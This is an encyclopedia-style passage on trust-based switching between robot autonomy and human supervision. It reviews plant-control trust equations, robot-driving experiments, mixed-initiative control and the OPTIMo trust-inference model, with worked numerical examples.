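# Trust-based switching between autonomous planning and human supervision in robots

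## What is switched, and why trust enters the decision

Trust-based switching is a method for deciding, while a robot is working, whether the robot or a person should plan its movements. Most of the time, the robot plans for itself while a supervisor watches. Planning or control passes between them according to an estimate of trust, usually the supervisor's trust in the robot and sometimes the robot's rating of the supervisor.

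Suppose a wheeled robot must reach a point beyond two obstacles. The gap between them is wide enough to drive through, but the robot's planner uses a map divided into cells and treats a whole cell as blocked even if an obstacle fills only a corner of it. The map therefore shows no gap, and the planner returns a long, safe detour. A supervisor using the robot's onboard camera can see the gap and could guide the robot through. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) presents a switching system built around this situation. The shortcut saves time, but it is riskier because the robot has sensed only part of its surroundings and the supervisor knows little more than the robot transmits. Guiding one robot also takes her attention away from the others.

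### Switching and blending

In the autonomous mode, the robot plans its own path or actions and carries them out. In the manual mode, a person either plans the path or steers. Wang and colleagues' supervisor sets waypoints and the robot drives itself from one to the next, so the person takes over only the planning. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, studied a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that lets a remote user look around. Their user takes over with a joystick and directly sets the speed and rate of turn. The researchers added a one-second delay to the controls to imitate a network, which would matter much less to someone placing waypoints.

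Many arrangements lie between full autonomy and direct manual control. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, describes a "safeguarded" mode in which the person steers but the robot blocks commands that would cause a collision. The survey treats such modes as points on a continuum, and real systems often mix them.

Switching means that one party is in control at a time. In Kalliokoski and colleagues' version the robot's command *u* follows a two-line rule:

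- *u* = *u*ₕ (the human's command) if the user gives input
- *u* = *u*ₐ (the autonomous controller's command) otherwise

Blending mixes the two commands:

*u* = α*u*ₕ + (1 − α)*u*ₐ, with α between 0 and 1.

*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives an example with α fixed at 0.5, so that the operator and the obstacle-avoidance software count equally. If the operator commands 1 metre per second and the software commands 0.4, the robot drives at 0.7. Averaging is riskier for steering. If the operator steers to the left of a post and the software steers to the right, the average points at the post. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), Oh, Wu and colleagues warn that a blended action may be worse than either of the actions it combines. They also point out that switching is blending with a step function, in which α can only be 0 or 1.

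Kalliokoski and colleagues compared button-operated switching with a third arrangement, in which the robot always drives and the user's input changes the costs on the planner's map, bending the path to one side. They expected switching to tire people more, since users have to manage the transitions. In two studies, each with a final sample of 20 people, the bending method was about as efficient as switching but did not significantly reduce the workload that users reported, though samples of that size could miss a modest difference. The studies give no reason to rule switching out, and neither arrangement used any estimate of trust.

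### Trust and reliance

Much of this literature follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here a robot, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure could harm them. Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the person leaves the robot in control or takes over. Trust makes people more likely to rely on the robot, but workload, perceived risk, lack of time and the effort of changing modes also affect the decision.

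A supervisor's decision to take over from a robot also depends on self-confidence, their belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes a pair of questions based on the prediction that people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. In an invented example with both rated from 0 to 1, a supervisor with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.9 would take over. Another, with trust of 0.4 and self-confidence of 0.2, would leave the robot alone despite trusting it less than the first supervisor does.

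Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Workload can also separate trust from reliance. A supervisor may notice that one robot is cornering badly but leave it in control because a second robot is stuck and needs her more. A log of her actions would show reliance even if she trusts the robot less. In the scene with the gap, she may trust the robot and still take over the planning because she can see something that is missing from its map.

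*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but the strength of the link between people's trust ratings and their behaviour varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions. Stated trust and actual use differed so much that the experimenters coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

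Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's ability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See illustrate overreliance with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) also mentions overtrust in evacuation and alarm scenarios.

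Lee and See also note that people can trust one function of a machine and not another. The supervisor at the gap might trust the robot to report obstacles and follow waypoints but have little trust in its planner, and a single trust score per robot cannot represent both judgments. Lee and See point out that someone who has switched to manual control often can't see how the automation would have performed, which may be one reason why trust recovers incompletely after the automation improves. A rule that takes control from the robot whenever trust is low could therefore leave the robot no chance to regain that trust.

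### What an estimate of trust is for

Trust is an imperfect guide to behaviour, but one reason to compute it is to help predict when a supervisor will take over. A robot that can foresee a takeover could choose an action the supervisor will accept, or ask for help before she interrupts.

Another reason is that one person cannot guide several robots through several gaps at once. Wang and colleagues' software computes a trust estimate for each robot and suggests that the supervisor work with the one whose estimate has risen most, provided the rise exceeds a threshold.

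An engineer can also use trust as a proxy for expected performance. In the same system, robots with higher trust estimates receive more destinations to visit, which makes sense if trust reflects ability.

These are three different uses, and a trust value that works for one can fail for another. Suppose a supervisor's trust in a robot is 0.9 and the robot fails on half its runs. The 0.9 may predict very well that she will leave the robot alone, but it is a very poor guide to how many destinations the robot can handle, and the rule for sharing out work would give the most to the robot she overtrusts. Trust can predict her behaviour even when it is poorly calibrated, but it has to be well calibrated to stand in for performance. One could also object to using it as a stand-in because the engineer could use the robot's success rate directly. The best reply is probably that the supervisor knows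 things the success rate omits, such as what she has seen through the camera, but this reply holds only if her own judgement enters the estimate somewhere.

Designs also differ in whether low or high trust brings the person in. In many, falling trust does so, because the robot seems to be failing. Wang and colleagues instead bring the person in when trust is high, and acknowledge that a number of other designs do the opposite. Their robot's own plans are safe but slow. The person supplies a faster, riskier route, which she should do only if she trusts the robot to follow it. A separate monitor returns the robot to the autonomous mode if it comes too close to an obstacle.

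### How researchers measure trust

Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in automation, sixteen of them forms of self-report. Researchers most often used questionnaires they had written themselves, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

Established questionnaires measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one scale for judgements of performance, with items such as "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", and another for feelings, with items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". People usually answer long questionnaires before or after the task, and answers given afterwards depend on memory and are influenced by how the task turned out. According to *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026), such ratings can miss rapid changes during the task. This makes them nearly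 unusable for a switching rule, which has to act before the task is over.

Ratings during the task solve part of the problem. A supervisor can give a single score every few minutes, or indicate whether her trust has gone up, stayed the same or gone down since the last report. Kohn and colleagues regard the second method as minimally disruptive, but it records only changes in trust, so it needs frequent sampling. Every request for a rating also draws some of the supervisor's attention away from the robots. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) treats self-reports as generally too intrusive for applied settings.

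Trust can be inferred from the supervisor's behaviour, such as how often she takes over, how long she hesitates before accepting a suggestion, and whether she double-checks. The system can record all of this without asking her anything. But busy people may rely on a machine by default, and when nobody interacts with the robot there may be nothing to record. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out, two people can both decide to rely on a machine while holding quite different opinions of it, and their behaviour alone won't show the difference. Trust can also be inferred from heart rate, gaze and brain activity, though measuring these usually requires special equipment.

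A supervisor's intervention can be evidence of either trust or distrust in the robot. Kohn and colleagues class intervention as a sign of distrust, but Wang and colleagues assume in their model that a supervisor is more likely to step in and plan for a robot when she trusts it more. Each reading suits its own setting, so no fixed rule for inferring trust from takeovers will work for both.

### Hidden variables and beliefs

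Nobody can observe trust directly, so many systems treat it as a hidden variable, a quantity assumed to influence what people do but not measured by any sensor. A driver's tiredness is also hidden in this sense, but a car that keeps drifting out of its lane is evidence of it.

A belief about a hidden variable is a set of probabilities, one for each value the variable might have. Each new observation shifts probability towards the values that would have made that observation likely.

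As an invented example, suppose a supervisor's trust is either high or low, with a 50% chance of each, and stays the same throughout. In any given minute, she takes over with probability 10% if her trust is high and 40% if it is low. A minute without a takeover therefore has a 90% chance under high trust and a 60% chance under low trust, so after one such minute the probability of high trust rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. A second minute without a takeover raises it to about 69%. If she then takes over in the third minute, it drops to 36%.

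Wang and colleagues' design would suggest the reverse assumption. If takeovers have a 40% chance under high trust and a 10% chance under low trust, the same three minutes end with a 64% probability of high trust. Both calculations are correct. They differ only in the assumed link between trust and behaviour, which the designer has to learn from data or guess.

Wang and colleagues' model uses a finer scale, on which trust can take any value from 0 to 1. It updates its estimate of the supervisor's trust using her interventions, her occasional reports that trust has risen or fallen, her occasional direct ratings, and scores for how the robot and the person are performing. Combining these sources is sensible because the ratings can correct a wrong reading of her behaviour, though only as often as she gives them.

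### Four questions for any system

Papers on trust-based switching use the word "trust" for several different quantities, and they report results from very different kinds of test. Anyone comparing two systems needs four answers about each:

1. **Whose trust in whom?** It may be the supervisor's trust in the robot, or a score that the machine assigns to the supervisor. The second is an operator rating, and it has little to do with anyone's attitude.
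2. **Computed from what?** An estimate built only from the robot's success rate cannot reveal that a supervisor overtrusts the robot, because nothing about the supervisor went into it.
3. **Which change of control does it trigger?** High trust may bring the person in or keep her out. The estimate may also trigger no change by itself and only produce a suggestion that she can decline.
4. **What did the researchers measure, and against what baseline?** Time, collisions, workload and the number of takeovers are different outcomes, and a system can improve one while making another worse.

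A trust-based system may beat a fully autonomous robot simply because a person was available to help. To show that the trust estimate itself helps, an experiment has to compare it with a simpler way of calling on the same person, such as a threshold on the robot's recent failures or the plain button that Kalliokoski and colleagues gave their users.

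## Operators who choose for themselves: plant control and robot driving

With a plain button, the person alone decides whether to switch. Psychologists studied how people make that decision long before roboticists tried to predict or replace it, and the first experiments did not involve robots.

### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill microbes. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the same work by hand. To see what made operators switch between the two, the researchers introduced faults and asked them to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 10.

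A fault made the plant deliver more or less than the operator had set. With a 30% fault, a setting of 14 might produce 9.8 or 18.2. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the work for fighter cockpits, list average fault sizes of 15, 20, 30 and 35%. Moray told Raeth and Reising that the error varied at random around each average, so operators did not see a constant error. The operators were inexperienced, so the results may not apply to professionals.

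### An equation for trust

From the ratings, Lee and Moray derived what they called a trust transfer function, using time-series analysis, a statistical method for data in which each value depends partly on earlier ones. Raeth and Reising print it as:

trustₜ = 0.570 trustₜ₋₁ − 0.740 faultₜ + (0.740 × 0.400) faultₜ₋₁ + 0.062 performanceₜ − (0.062 × 0.210) performanceₜ₋₁

Here *t* marks the current value and *t* − 1 the one before it. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Fault is 0 when nothing is wrong and 1 to 4 for the four fault sizes. Performance runs from 0 to 100 and is the percentage of the best possible result that the operator and the automation achieve together.

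The first term carries over 57% of the previous trust value. The second subtracts 0.74 for each step in the fault code, and the fourth adds 0.062 for each point of performance. The other two terms correct for the previous fault and the previous performance.

Take an invented operator whose plant has been running without faults at a performance of 80. Her predicted trust settles at about 9.1. A 30% fault (code 3) then appears and performance falls to 70:

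0.570 × 9.1 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.296 × 0 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 80 = 6.3

If the fault then clears and performance returns to 80, trust recovers quickly at first and then slowly.

| Rating | Fault code | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | 9.1 |
| During the fault | 3 | 70 | 6.3 |
| First after it clears | 0 | 80 | 8.5 |
| Second after it clears | 0 | 80 | 8.8 |

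The third term of the equation offsets some of the loss that the first term carries forward, which is why a past fault seems to raise trust. A fault immediately lowers trust by 2.22 points. Of these, 1.27 would carry over to the next rating, but the third term restores 0.89, leaving a loss of about 0.4. A persistent fault lowers trust much more. If the fault stays at code 3 and performance stays at 70, predicted trust keeps falling towards 4.9.

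Ratings from two or more steps back did not improve the fit, so the operators' trust seems to have depended on recent experience, at least in this plant. The definition of performance is harder to defend if the equation is supposed to predict trust in the automation. Performance is a joint score, so an operator who runs the plant badly by hand lowers her own predicted trust in the automatic controllers. The equation also has no ceiling, so with no faults and performance held above about 88, predicted trust settles above 10.

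Raeth and Reising found another limit of the equation when they applied it to the cockpit. They needed to represent a complete failure, so they gave a 100% fault the code 5. Lee advised them to use that code for a 45% fault, which was closer to what his data could support. They kept 100% and acknowledged that they had no experimental data for the extension. They also gave the simulated pilot a longer memory, added a term for danger, and ran the model through a simulated three-hour strike mission, without asking any pilots for ratings. The coefficients describe novices dealing with moderate faults in one simulated plant, and there is no particular reason to expect the same values elsewhere. Wang and colleagues later built on the form of the equation in their multi-robot system.

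### Trust minus self-confidence

The equation predicts trust, but not what the operator will do. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (also the title of his 1994 article with Moray), reports four experiments on the same kind of plant. In the second, operators rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automatic controllers.

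A time-series model built on these two ratings, plus a bias for each individual, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. At 100%, the model would match every rise and fall in use, and at 0% it would do no better than always predicting the average. This is a strong result for human behaviour, but it doesn't show that the difference between the two ratings explains that much on its own. Models of this type also use recent values of the thing they predict, so part of the fit may come from people leaving the plant as it was. The individual biases contribute too, since two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could still differ in how much they used the controllers.

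The third experiment replicated the result with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. A switching system would therefore have to learn something about each new supervisor before it could predict her behaviour well. Some later systems try to compute the supervisor's self-confidence as well as her trust.

In a similar plant study, Muir and Moray (1996) also found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. They proposed that trust grows first from faith in a machine, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. The disagreement is about how trust develops, not about the link between trust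 and use.

### Driving a robot that sometimes turns the wrong way

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) doubted that methods from plant control, where the plant stays in place and the operator can watch the same few readings all day, would carry over to robots unchanged. Their participants drove a real robot through a slalom course, passing each gate on a set side while doing other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or choose a shared mode, in which they steered with some protection against collisions. The researchers made the workload heavy enough that participants needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. They also programmed the robot to turn the wrong way on certain stretches early, midway or late in a run.

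Drops in reliability affected trust, as well as how often and when people switched modes. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, note that once the robot was reliable again, Desai's drivers waited longer before returning to the autonomous mode than they had before abandoning it. Victor Riley, a researcher on automation use, expected the same of pilots. Raeth and Reising report his reasoning that a pilot who can do the automated task by hand and uses the automation mainly to save work will treat its failure as more important than its recovery.

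A rule that imitates human switching has to reproduce this asymmetry. With one threshold, the rule hands control to the person when trust falls below, say, 0.5, and returns it to the robot as soon as trust rises above 0.5 again. To copy the drivers, it needs either a trust estimate that recovers slowly or a second, higher threshold for the return. Copying them may not be wise, though. Their delay in returning control is sensible if the robot is likely to fail again, but it wastes effort if someone has fixed the robot.

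Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, searched the same data for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without asking the driver. After each wrong turn, the driver had heard a warning giving the number of errors so far and the penalty. They measured how many warnings drivers heard before changing modes and how long they took to react to the last one. Reactions were slowest when the robot became unreliable near the start of the run, perhaps because drivers did not yet know what normal behaviour looked like.

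People who had accumulated more warnings trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) and spent more of their time in the autonomous mode (correlation 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that drivers facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's errors from their own and settled for the easier mode. A simpler explanation is that the robot made its planned wrong turns while driving itself, so people who left it in control longer gave it more chances to trigger warnings. Under either explanation, a driver can distrust a robot and keep using it. Warnings also provide little evidence about switching, because only 39 of the 400 mode changes across the three conditions followed one.

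In another experiment, published in 2013, the group recorded trust while people were driving as well as in questionnaires afterward. Early failures reduced trust in a way that did not show up in the later questionnaires. Trust also showed inertia. Feedback to the drivers changed how they divided control, independently of their trust, so a designer may improve people's choice of mode through the display without changing their trust.

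A regression analysis of Desai and colleagues' 2012 experiment found that participants' trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, says operators trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening around it. If that holds for other supervisors, an estimate of a supervisor's trust may rise as the supervisor becomes less able to notice a failure.

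### When the robot can switch too

Desai's drivers alone chose the mode. Chiou and colleagues compared this arrangement, which they call human-initiative control, with mixed-initiative control, in which either the operator or the robot's software can change modes at any moment.

Twenty people took part, 10 in each arrangement. Each person guided a simulated wheeled robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times. In the manual mode, they steered with a joypad. In the autonomous mode, they clicked on a destination and the robot planned and drove the route. Every run included two 30-second disruptions. In one, noise in the robot's laser scanner disrupted its navigation. In the other, the operator had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical, which made manual driving harder.

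The software's switching rule compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed expected under an ideal planner, and changed modes when the gap suggested that the current driver was struggling. The rule used no estimate of trust. The researchers had tuned it on the choices of earlier operators.

After each run, participants rated their trust in the robot and in themselves on a five-point scale. Average trust in the robot was 4.39 under human initiative and 4.71 under mixed initiative, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the mixed-initiative group, trust in the robot rose from 4.6 after the first run to 4.9 after the fifth, and self-trust rose from 3.75 to 4.5. Both increases were significant, but those in the human-initiative group were not. People evidently did not resent a robot that could take the controls, though differences are hard to detect when ratings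 are this close to the top of the scale.

Trust did not correlate in either group with how often operators changed modes, how much they used the autonomous mode or how fast they finished. In the mixed-initiative group, operators with a greater sense of shared understanding, meaning that they and the robot could read each other's intentions, tended to finish faster and initiated fewer mode changes.

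The averages give little support to trust minus self-confidence as a predictor of automation use either. Under human initiative, trust and self-trust were almost equal, yet people spent 79.9% of their time in the autonomous mode. Under mixed initiative, trust was about half a point higher than self-trust, and people spent 76.8% of their time in that mode. This is only a rough check on Lee's result, because the software made some of the mode changes under mixed initiative and the self-trust questions were about success at the whole task rather than skill at driving by hand. Still, the plant model may not transfer to a robot whose autonomous mode nearly everyone likes.

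Chiou and colleagues also measured locus of control, a personality trait that reflects how much people believe their own actions, rather than luck or powerful others, determine what happens to them. Under human initiative, people with a stronger belief in their own control trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). The study found no such link under mixed initiative. The researchers suggest that people who feel responsible for outcomes find it hard to hand over control, and so never learn how reliable the robot is. This explanation seems to require that locus of control predict how much time people spent in the autonomous mode, but it did not. With ten people in each group and many pairs of measures to compare, a single correlation could easily be due to chance. Nobody in the sample had a strongly external locus of control, so the study provides no evidence about such people.

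### Does switching by trust help the task?

Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help "predict and optimize the dynamic allocation of functions" between people and machines. The plant experiments support prediction much better than optimization. None of the experiments described here assigned control according to the operator's trust and compared the results with another way of dividing the work.

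When disturbances impaired their ability to run the plant by hand, very few of Lee and Moray's operators switched to automatic control, even when keeping manual control led to a catastrophic failure. A program that had learned to predict these operators' choices would have predicted correctly and left them in charge, which is a reason to doubt that such predictions should decide when to switch.

Operators can also abandon automation because of harmless faults. Muir and Moray found that trust fell after faults that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Suppose an automatic controller succeeds on 90% of runs and the operator on 75%. She rates her trust in the controller at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6. A harmless fault lowers her trust to 5, below her self-confidence, so she takes over and the expected success rate drops by 15 points. Software that switched modes by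 comparing the same two ratings would cause the same drop.

People also make the opposite error. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) asked 12 people to steer a small robot through a maze taped on the floor while a tablet on the robot showed suggested directions, which an experimenter secretly chose. Although the maze was simple enough to solve by eye, all but one of those who received misleading directions straight after a run of perfect ones followed them into a dead end. This may be partly because people make up their minds early. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough evidence.

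Trust is still a somewhat useful signal for switching. When plant faults made automatic control impossible, operators correctly switched to manual. Trust seems to work best when the automation fails visibly and the person can still do the job, and worst when the person is struggling. A rule that also used the operator's performance would cover some of the cases where trust is a poor guide.

Low trust also led plant operators to check the automation more often, which may be a more useful effect than the switching. This happened in the last of the thesis experiments, and Muir and Moray saw the same pattern. Checking more often takes attention but doesn't change who is in control. When its trust estimate falls, a system could therefore show the supervisor more of what the robot is doing before it offers her the controls.

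## Estimating trust from a supervisor's interventions

The plant operators and robot drivers told researchers how much they trusted the machine. Between such ratings, a switching rule needs other evidence, such as interventions. In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which estimates a supervisor's trust from her interventions, the robot's performance, and her occasional trust reports. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) describes the model in full and tests a robot that reacts to the model's estimates.

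The robot uses a camera to follow a visible boundary, such as a coastline or the edge of a road. Its software splits each image into two regions by colour or brightness, finds the line between them and steers along it. The supervisor sees the camera view with an arrow showing the robot's steering command. She takes over by pushing a gamepad stick and returns control by releasing it, so she alone decides when to switch. The software also compares her steering with its own and adjusts its settings to match, so she may intervene to teach the robot as well as to rescue it.

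### How OPTIMo works

OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1. Every three seconds, it updates the probability of each of 300 evenly spaced values for that number. At the start, all values are equally likely, because people told Xu that they could not confidently rate a robot they had never used.

The first part of the model describes how performance changes trust. Performance, *p*, is the share of camera frames in the last three seconds in which the software found a boundary to follow. The expected new value of trust is:

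new trust = old trust + *b* + *c* × *p* + *d* × (change in *p*)

The weights *b*, *c* and *d* differ from person to person. The model includes the last term because users said their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable. It also allows the new value to vary slightly around this expected value.

For one participant, *b* was −0.0089, *c* was 0.0153 and *d* was 0.0029. While the robot performs perfectly, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 every three seconds. When the robot first fails, trust drops by 0.0118, and then by 0.0089 every three seconds until the robot recovers. Thirty seconds of complete failure lower trust by about 0.09, and the next thirty seconds of perfect tracking raise it by about 0.07.

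The second part links trust to interventions. For the same participant, the probability of an intervention in any three-second window is:

S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9887 × change in trust + 83.84 × outside reason)

Here S is the logistic function, S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The first number reflects a general tendency to intervene. "Outside reason" is 1 when the route calls for a different boundary and 0 otherwise. If there is no outside reason and trust is steady at 0.8, the sum is 5.5 and the probability is 99.6%. If trust is steady at 0.87 instead, the probability is 0.4%.

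Trust is rarely steady, though, and the weight on its change is very large. While the robot works well, the rise in trust of 0.0064 subtracts 63 from the sum, so an intervention is unlikely unless trust is below about 0.43. When the robot first fails, the drop of 0.0118 adds 117, which makes an intervention practically certain even at full trust. For this person, an intervention is therefore good evidence that trust has just fallen, but it gives little information about how high trust was.

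The remaining evidence comes from the supervisor's own reports. During the task, she can press a button to indicate that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. OPTIMo allows for wrong presses because several users admitted to making them. After each session she rates her trust, and the model treats the rating as the true value plus or minus a typical error of 0.1.

### One update with small numbers

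The earlier example of a belief about trust assumed that trust stayed fixed, but OPTIMo must also allow trust to change. Suppose, for illustration, that trust can only be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The robot performs badly for one step, so trust has a 50% chance of falling one level, unless it is already at the lowest. The supervisor then intervenes.

| Trust | Belief before | After the bad performance | Chance of intervening | After she intervenes |
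|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 15% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 29.6% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 45% | 60% | 66.7% |

The third column comes from moving half of each probability down a level. At 0.6, for example, half of the original 50% remains and half of the 30% arrives from above, which makes 40%. The last column is the third multiplied by the fourth, with each result divided by their total, 40.5%. Average trust falls from 0.62 to 0.54 because of the robot's performance, and then to 0.47 because of the intervention. If the supervisor had left the robot alone, the average would have risen from 0.54 to 0.58.

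A direct rating can correct the estimate. Suppose she now rates her trust at 0.6, and that she has a 50% chance of giving that rating if her trust is 0.6 and a 25% chance if it is one level away. The probability that her trust is 0.6 then rises from 29.6% to 46%, and the average recovers to 0.50.

OPTIMo does the same calculation for every pair of old and new values, because interventions and button presses depend partly on the change in trust. Its belief can have two peaks when the evidence conflicts, for example when the software follows the wrong road with complete success, so that *p* is 1 while the supervisor keeps intervening. Xu recommends using the average of the belief rather than the most probable value, which can jump suddenly from one peak to the other.

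### Fitting the model to one person

Xu gave each supervisor a separate set of weights partly because of an experiment in which 30 people watched a simulated drone follow roads while the researchers deliberately impaired its software. Trust fell on average after an unexplained failure in the middle of a road, but rose slightly in runs where the drone failed at an intersection, which people knew it could not handle. Personal factors, such as expertise and attitudes, predicted changes in trust better than events during the run did. That comparison began with 52 possible factors and only 120 runs, so it may exaggerate the difference. But the intersection result is a problem for any model based on performance, such as OPTIMo, whose *p* is the same whether or not the supervisor excuses a failure.

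To train and test OPTIMo, the researchers recruited 21 roboticists from seven Canadian universities. Each supervised a simulated drone in ten short sessions, flying over satellite images of a highway, a forest path, a coastline and a fjord. An on-screen score grew at a tenth of its normal rate during manual steering, which gave people a reason to leave the robot in control. The researchers fitted each person's weights to data from the first five sessions. The fitting procedure estimates how trust changed over those sessions, adjusts the weights to suit that estimate, and repeats both steps until the weights stabilize.

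The researchers then compared OPTIMo's predictions with the ratings people gave after the last five sessions. They also tested two kinds of regression equation that predict trust, one of the form Lee and Moray fitted to their plant operators and one from Xu's earlier work. The errors below are on the 0-to-1 trust scale and weight large misses more heavily.

| Model | Fitted to | Average error |
|---|---|---|
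| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | each person | 0.16 |
| OPTIMo, updated about once a session | each person | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's form, robot's own failure rate | each person | 0.32 |
| Lee and Moray's form, plus an outside measure of performance | each person | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's form, plus an outside measure of performance | everyone together | 0.14 |
| Xu's earlier equation, without the drone's true accuracy | each person | 0.76 |
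| Xu's earlier equation | everyone together | 0.19 |

Both regression equations did much better when the researchers fitted them to everyone's data together, probably because one person's first five sessions produced only five ratings, far too few for an equation that learns from ratings alone. OPTIMo can be fitted to one person because it also learns from interventions and button presses in every three-second window. The pooled version of Lee and Moray's equation still slightly outperformed the fast version of OPTIMo, but it relied on a measure of true performance that a working robot would not normally have.

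The evidence that OPTIMo tracks changes in one person's trust is weaker. Its predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for 7 of the 21 participants. A running total of button presses, a method from Desai's group, did so for 8. With only five ratings per person, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so these counts don't show that either method failed for the other participants, but they give no reason to prefer OPTIMo, the more complicated method. The comparison also lacks a very simple baseline, such as predicting that each rating will equal the previous one.

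OPTIMo predicted interventions correctly in about 73% of windows in a later study with 46 people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants intervened. If they left the robot alone in 75% of windows, a program that always predicted no intervention would be correct 75% of the time.

Another weakness is that OPTIMo's step sizes never shrink, so a failure in the hundredth session lowers trust as much as one in the first. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) makes this objection to OPTIMo's whole family of models and favours a method that in effect keeps a tally of good and bad experiences. With a tally, one failure after 4 successes in 5 attempts lowers the success rate from 80% to 67%, but one failure after 40 successes in 50 attempts lowers it only to 78%. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling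 and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, report an error of 0.072 for another Bayesian model fitted to each of 39 people, though on a different task.

### A robot that slows down when trust falls

OPTIMo only estimates trust, but Xu's next project used that estimate to change how the robot drove. When estimated trust dropped by more than a set amount within about 15 seconds, the robot slowed down and smoothed its steering. It returned to normal once the estimate had risen by a second amount. The first threshold was based on the typical fall in estimated trust during the supervisor's past interventions, and the second on the typical rise before she reported a gain in trust. The slower driving was meant to damp jerky movements and to signal hesitation so that the supervisor would step in, though she still decided whether to take over.

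The 46 participants worked with three versions of a simulated drone. All three could learn from a person's steering, and two also reacted to estimated trust. The mild version slowed to 80% of normal speed and the strong one to 60%, with heavier smoothing. On average, both covered more of the boundary and needed fewer interventions than the ordinary version, but no single measure differed significantly. When Xu ranked the versions on coverage and interventions combined, the mild one came first, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.061). There was stronger evidence in participants' opinions, which rated the mild version highest on trust and collaboration combined (p = 0.003). Participants found the strong version more collaborative than the ordinary one but trusted it less, and many complained that it was extremely slow.

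Twelve of the participants later rode in a self-driving research vehicle on a 1-kilometre gravel course at the Canadian Space Agency. On average, they finished somewhat faster with the mild version than with the ordinary one and intervened about as often, but neither the measured results nor their opinions differed significantly between the two. The trust models, trained on the drone, predicted ratings less accurately in the car, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.14 in the drone study. Many passengers were visibly tense at first and drove at 2 to 6 kilometres per hour, so the models' weights may have needed refitting for a machine that could hurt its passengers.

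Both experiments support the cautious driving better than the trust estimate behind it, though Xu regards them as support for trust-seeking robots. Nobody tested a robot that slowed whenever its camera software lost the boundary or the supervisor took control. Such a robot would have been cautious at many of the same moments without modelling trust.

### Groups of supervisors

A personal model requires each new supervisor to first spend time producing data, which took about 20 minutes in Xu's study. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model for a group of similar people could replace a personal one.

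The study's 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, and the supervisor intervened by changing its radius with a slider. A wide ring moved faster but was more likely to miss people. Participants also did subtraction problems while supervising. They reported changes in trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

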